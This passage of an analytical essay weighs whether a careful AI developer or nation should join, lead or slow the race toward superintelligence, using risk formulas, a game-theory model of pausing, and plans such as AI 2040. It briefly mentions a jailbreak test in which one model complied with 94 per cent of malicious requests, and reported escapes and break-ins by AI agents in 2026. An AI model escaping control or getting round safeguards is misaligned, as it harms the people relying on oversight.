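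0.17 + 0.11(1 − *q*).

Entry lowers the risk to 17 per cent with full protection but raises it to 28 per cent with none, because there are then two dangerous projects instead of one. Entry helps only if *q* is above about 0.73. When *q* is 0.9, the limit on *r* falls from three percentage points to less than two.

Amodei himself gives a reason to doubt that *q* is close to 1. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he warns that the worst AI companies "can still be a danger to everyone" however good the best ones are, and he therefore calls for laws. Rendall and colleagues raise the related problem of the *unilateralist's curse*. When several parties decide separately whether something is safe enough to do, the most optimistic one goes ahead and may be mistaken, which a leader can't prevent just by being careful itself.

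### Who judges which developer is more careful?

Any developer can convince itself that it is more careful than the others. Suppose two outside companies would each have a 20 per cent chance of failure, the same as the existing leader, but each puts its own chance at 10 per cent. If a tighter race adds two points of risk per entrant, both will conclude that entering makes the world safer. But since they are no safer than the leader, their entry only adds four points of risk. Even if developers judge their own care accurately on average, those that enter for this reason will tend to be the ones that overrate it.

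A company that admits this doubt should set a stricter condition for entering the race. If it thinks its chance of failure is equally likely to be 10 or 20 per cent, its expected advantage is five points instead of ten, and the limit on *r* falls to 1.5 points.

Anthropic offers some evidence for the comparison between China and America. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. These findings concern disclosure and misuse, and are much weaker evidence about which country would keep control of a superintelligent system. American companies reported the best-known escapes and break-ins by AI agents in 2026, although this may be because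 they disclose more.

The company supplying the evidence also has a stake in the answer. Amodei partly concedes this problem in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he doubts that society can safely entrust AI entirely to companies or to governments. He wants qualified outsiders to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers, including loss of control, and he wants governments to be able to block models that fail. Such a law would make a company's opinion of itself less important. It would also weaken the case for that company to lead, because *p*₀ − *pₑ* would shrink as the law made other developers more careful.

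The comparison must still hold when the careful developer is in the lead, perhaps years after it decided to enter. By then it will have investors, customers and a close rival, and it may loosen its promises, as Anthropic did in February. If loosening them raised its chance of failure from 10 to 17 per cent, the limit on *r* would fall to 0.9 points. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model by six weeks shows that a developer in a close race can still accept a short delay for the sake of caution.

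### Can the leader spend its lead?

Defenders reply that the careful developer can get ahead, then slow down and use the time for safety work that a developer under pressure would skip. This is their best reply because it explains why a lead would be good for people outside the leading company or country.

The leads of 2026 were too short for the plans that depend on them. On most estimates, Aschenbrenner's six-month pause would use up the entire American lead over China. He warns that theft could also erase the lead. He thinks someone could explain the key ideas behind a leading system in an hour's phone call, and that a thief that took fewer precautions could then overtake the country it stole from.

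A national lead also doesn't belong to any one company. If OpenAI and Anthropic are level, neither can slow down for a year just because China is a year behind both. Amodei's plan would address this by putting companies in democracies under a common legal framework. The national version of the argument therefore depends on domestic regulation, without which a longer lead wouldn't be of much use. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would spend a lead on safety, since it has talked of global dominance in AI but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would pursue the goals people gave it.

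Another reply is that developers at the frontier can make other developers more careful. Amodei says that rivals have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles, and that other developers have come to accept policies Anthropic had promoted for years. The company also supported the AI transparency laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. Anthropic similarly argues that safety talks with China will go best when the United States has a large lead.

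Influence belongs in the calculation. If the entrant's example lowers the existing leader's chance of failure by *d*, the condition becomes

*r* < *w*(*p*₀ − *pₑ*) + (1 − *w*)*d*.

In the example, a fall from 20 to 18 per cent raises the limit from 3 to 4.4 points. The new term counts only when the entrant doesn't lead, so it is a reason to be near the frontier but not to be first. OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators within hours, even though Anthropic had no clear lead. Some influence doesn't require being in the race. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to give away safety methods. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

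A longer lead reduces the pressure on the leader, but it may also make rivals try harder. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the debate in Washington as one about keeping American dominance and preventing China from catching up, and cites Anthropic's May paper as an example. That paper quotes a Chinese security analyst who, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, compared China to someone sharpening swords while the other side mounts a Gatling gun.

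### When two states would each rather pause

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. The model also shows when both states would pause. Its formulas use the leader's advantage in capability, Δ; the harm of a catastrophe relative to a safe win, *C*; the uncertainty about the technology, σ, which gives the weaker state a better chance; and the winner's advantage, *W*, which ranges from 0, if losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, if the loser gets nothing.

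If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The follower will join a leader that has paused if

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*P* − 1.

The leader will pause even if the follower races when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)(1 − *P*) − 1.

As the lead grows, *P* rises, so the leader becomes more willing to pause and the follower less willing. A follower would rarely win if it paused, so most of the wins it could get by racing are ones it would otherwise miss. A state level with its rival would win half the time even if it paused, so it gains less from taking the risk.

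Take a catastrophe twice as bad as a safe win is good (*C* = 2), with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1. The formulas give these results:

| Lead (Δ) | What the states do | Name in the paper | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Trust | 0 or 15% |
| 0.1 | Both race | Preemption | 15% |
| 0.2 | Leader pauses, follower races | Subversion | 6% |
| 0.4 | Leader pauses, follower races | Subversion | 1% |

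This example partly supports both sides of the argument. Lengthening a lead from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the risk by more than half, because the leader is then secure enough to pause alone. But two evenly matched states that trusted each other could have avoided the risk altogether, and a lead of only about 0.03 is enough to make the follower unwilling to join a pause. A small lead is the worst position here, because it discourages the follower from pausing but doesn't make it safe for the leader to pause alone.

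Aschenbrenner expects China to accept a deal once it knows it will lose. In this model, a follower in that position is harder to persuade unless the leader also offers it something. With a lead of 0.2, both states pause if *W* falls from 1 to about 0.65, which leaves the loser with roughly a third of what the winner gets. Aschenbrenner's plan therefore depends on its promise to share the benefits, and China would have to believe that promise before giving up its own chance of winning. With greater uncertainty (σ of 0.2 instead of 0.1), both states pause at the same lead without any sharing.

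When a catastrophe would be harmful enough, both states pause however large the lead is, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Safe Harmony. They think it is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Their evidence includes an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is shown to be safe, and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. This is fairly weak support, because public worry doesn't always change how much a government values winning. In the cases where only the leader pauses, the follower's fear matters most, and the follower is China, while most of the evidence comes from the United States and Britain.

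### Risks that a race between states adds

The follower in that model can race or pause but can't attack. Rendall and colleagues list war as one of three dangers of racing, along with being overtaken and losing control of the technology. A race would speed up the use of AI in military decisions and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. The two sides might also disagree about who was stronger, because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles. Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

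Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that the United States or China would start a war to stop the other's AI programme. Both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. The danger would be greatest if one side could see that the other's intelligence explosion had begun. That is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to offer China a deal at roughly that point. He knows a losing rival might attack and hopes generous terms would prevent it. Rendall and colleagues answer that he hasn't explained how the United States would get China to accept its terms, and that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator take power at home.

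For a state, then, *r* has to include the added chance of war as well as the effects of haste. If racing raised the chance of a catastrophic war by two percentage points, that alone would use up two-thirds of the allowance in the earlier example, before counting any risk from weaker safety work.

### A deal before anyone wins

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, reverses Aschenbrenner's order and puts the agreement first. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The subtitle is *Plan A* because the group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast.

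*A short summary of AI 2040* describes a plan in which each country first declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world pauses new training runs. After long negotiations, training resumes under a joint system called Total Research Transparency, which requires frontier companies to publish their algorithms. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, calls the joint system with China the plan's linchpin. The system is meant to answer the objection that China would carry on if the United States slowed down alone. Kokotajlo doesn't expect stagnation, and suggests in an interview summarised in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the economy could still double every year.

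Aschenbrenner's worry about secret cheating applies here too, and the risk grows as a pause lasts longer. In its scenario, the group gives a covert project a less than 10 per cent chance of success, so it thinks cheating wouldn't be worthwhile. A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China would gain from slowing the United States even if its own secret project failed. The agreement would slow China's open projects as well, which weakens the objection. But publishing algorithms would also help China catch up, so if the deal collapsed, the United States would return to the race with a shorter lead.

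How bad that would be depends on how the United States would have used its lead. The loss is serious if it would have slowed down, but it gives up much less by signing if it would have raced anyway. Gan's model provides some support for the plan's main mechanism. In the model, full openness removed the incentive to race, but only if nobody kept results secret.

The plan may also work only for a limited time. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which no inspection of data centres could prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a longer delay, potentially of decades. Rendall and colleagues put more hope in joint safety research, which could succeed even if the two governments never agreed on limits.

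### Keeping a lead, entering and accelerating

The argument is most convincing for a developer that already leads and wants to slow down. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of failure at its present speed and 5 per cent if it slows, while the rival behind it has a 20 per cent chance. If slowing gives the rival a chance *x* of taking over, the overall risk is 0.05(1 − *x*) + 0.2*x*. This is below 10 per cent as long as *x* is less than a third, so the leader can accept a substantial chance of losing first place and still make everyone safer. The limit is lower if the rival is more likely to fail, but a leader that refuses to take any chance of being overtaken cannot use its lead to improve safety.

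Entering the race is much harder to justify. The newcomer has to be considerably safer than the current leader in someone else's judgment, stay that way under pressure, have a decent chance of leading, and not speed up the others much. When several companies are already within months of each other, a new one is unlikely to meet all of these conditions.

A company that entered years ago faces a different calculation, because leaving may not undo the harm. Suppose its entry added six points of risk by tightening the race and removed three through its greater care, so it should have stayed out. If leaving now would recover only two of the six points and lose the three that its care removed, risk would rise by one point, so it should stay. Someone can therefore think Anthropic was wrong to join the race and would also be wrong to quit.

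The case for accelerating to widen a lead is the weakest of the three. The leader takes on the extra risk of haste immediately, but benefits only if it later slows down. Suppose haste adds three percentage points of risk, and using the extra lead for safety work would remove six. Accelerating then lowers overall risk only if the leader is more than 50 per cent likely to use the lead that way. The longest voluntary delays known from 2026 lasted weeks. A leader can always decide that its lead isn't long enough yet, particularly if its rival has accelerated in response.

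Restricting a rival's access to chips extends the leader's lead without the risks of rushing. It may still provoke the rival, and it does little for safety if the companies it protects keep racing each other. Amodei's January plan is therefore much easier to defend if American companies face binding limits.

A leader could make its case for staying ahead more credible by announcing in advance which test results would make it slow down, and for how long. Outside evaluators could then check whether it did. Without such a commitment, outsiders cannot tell a developer that keeps its lead for safety from one that simply wants to win.
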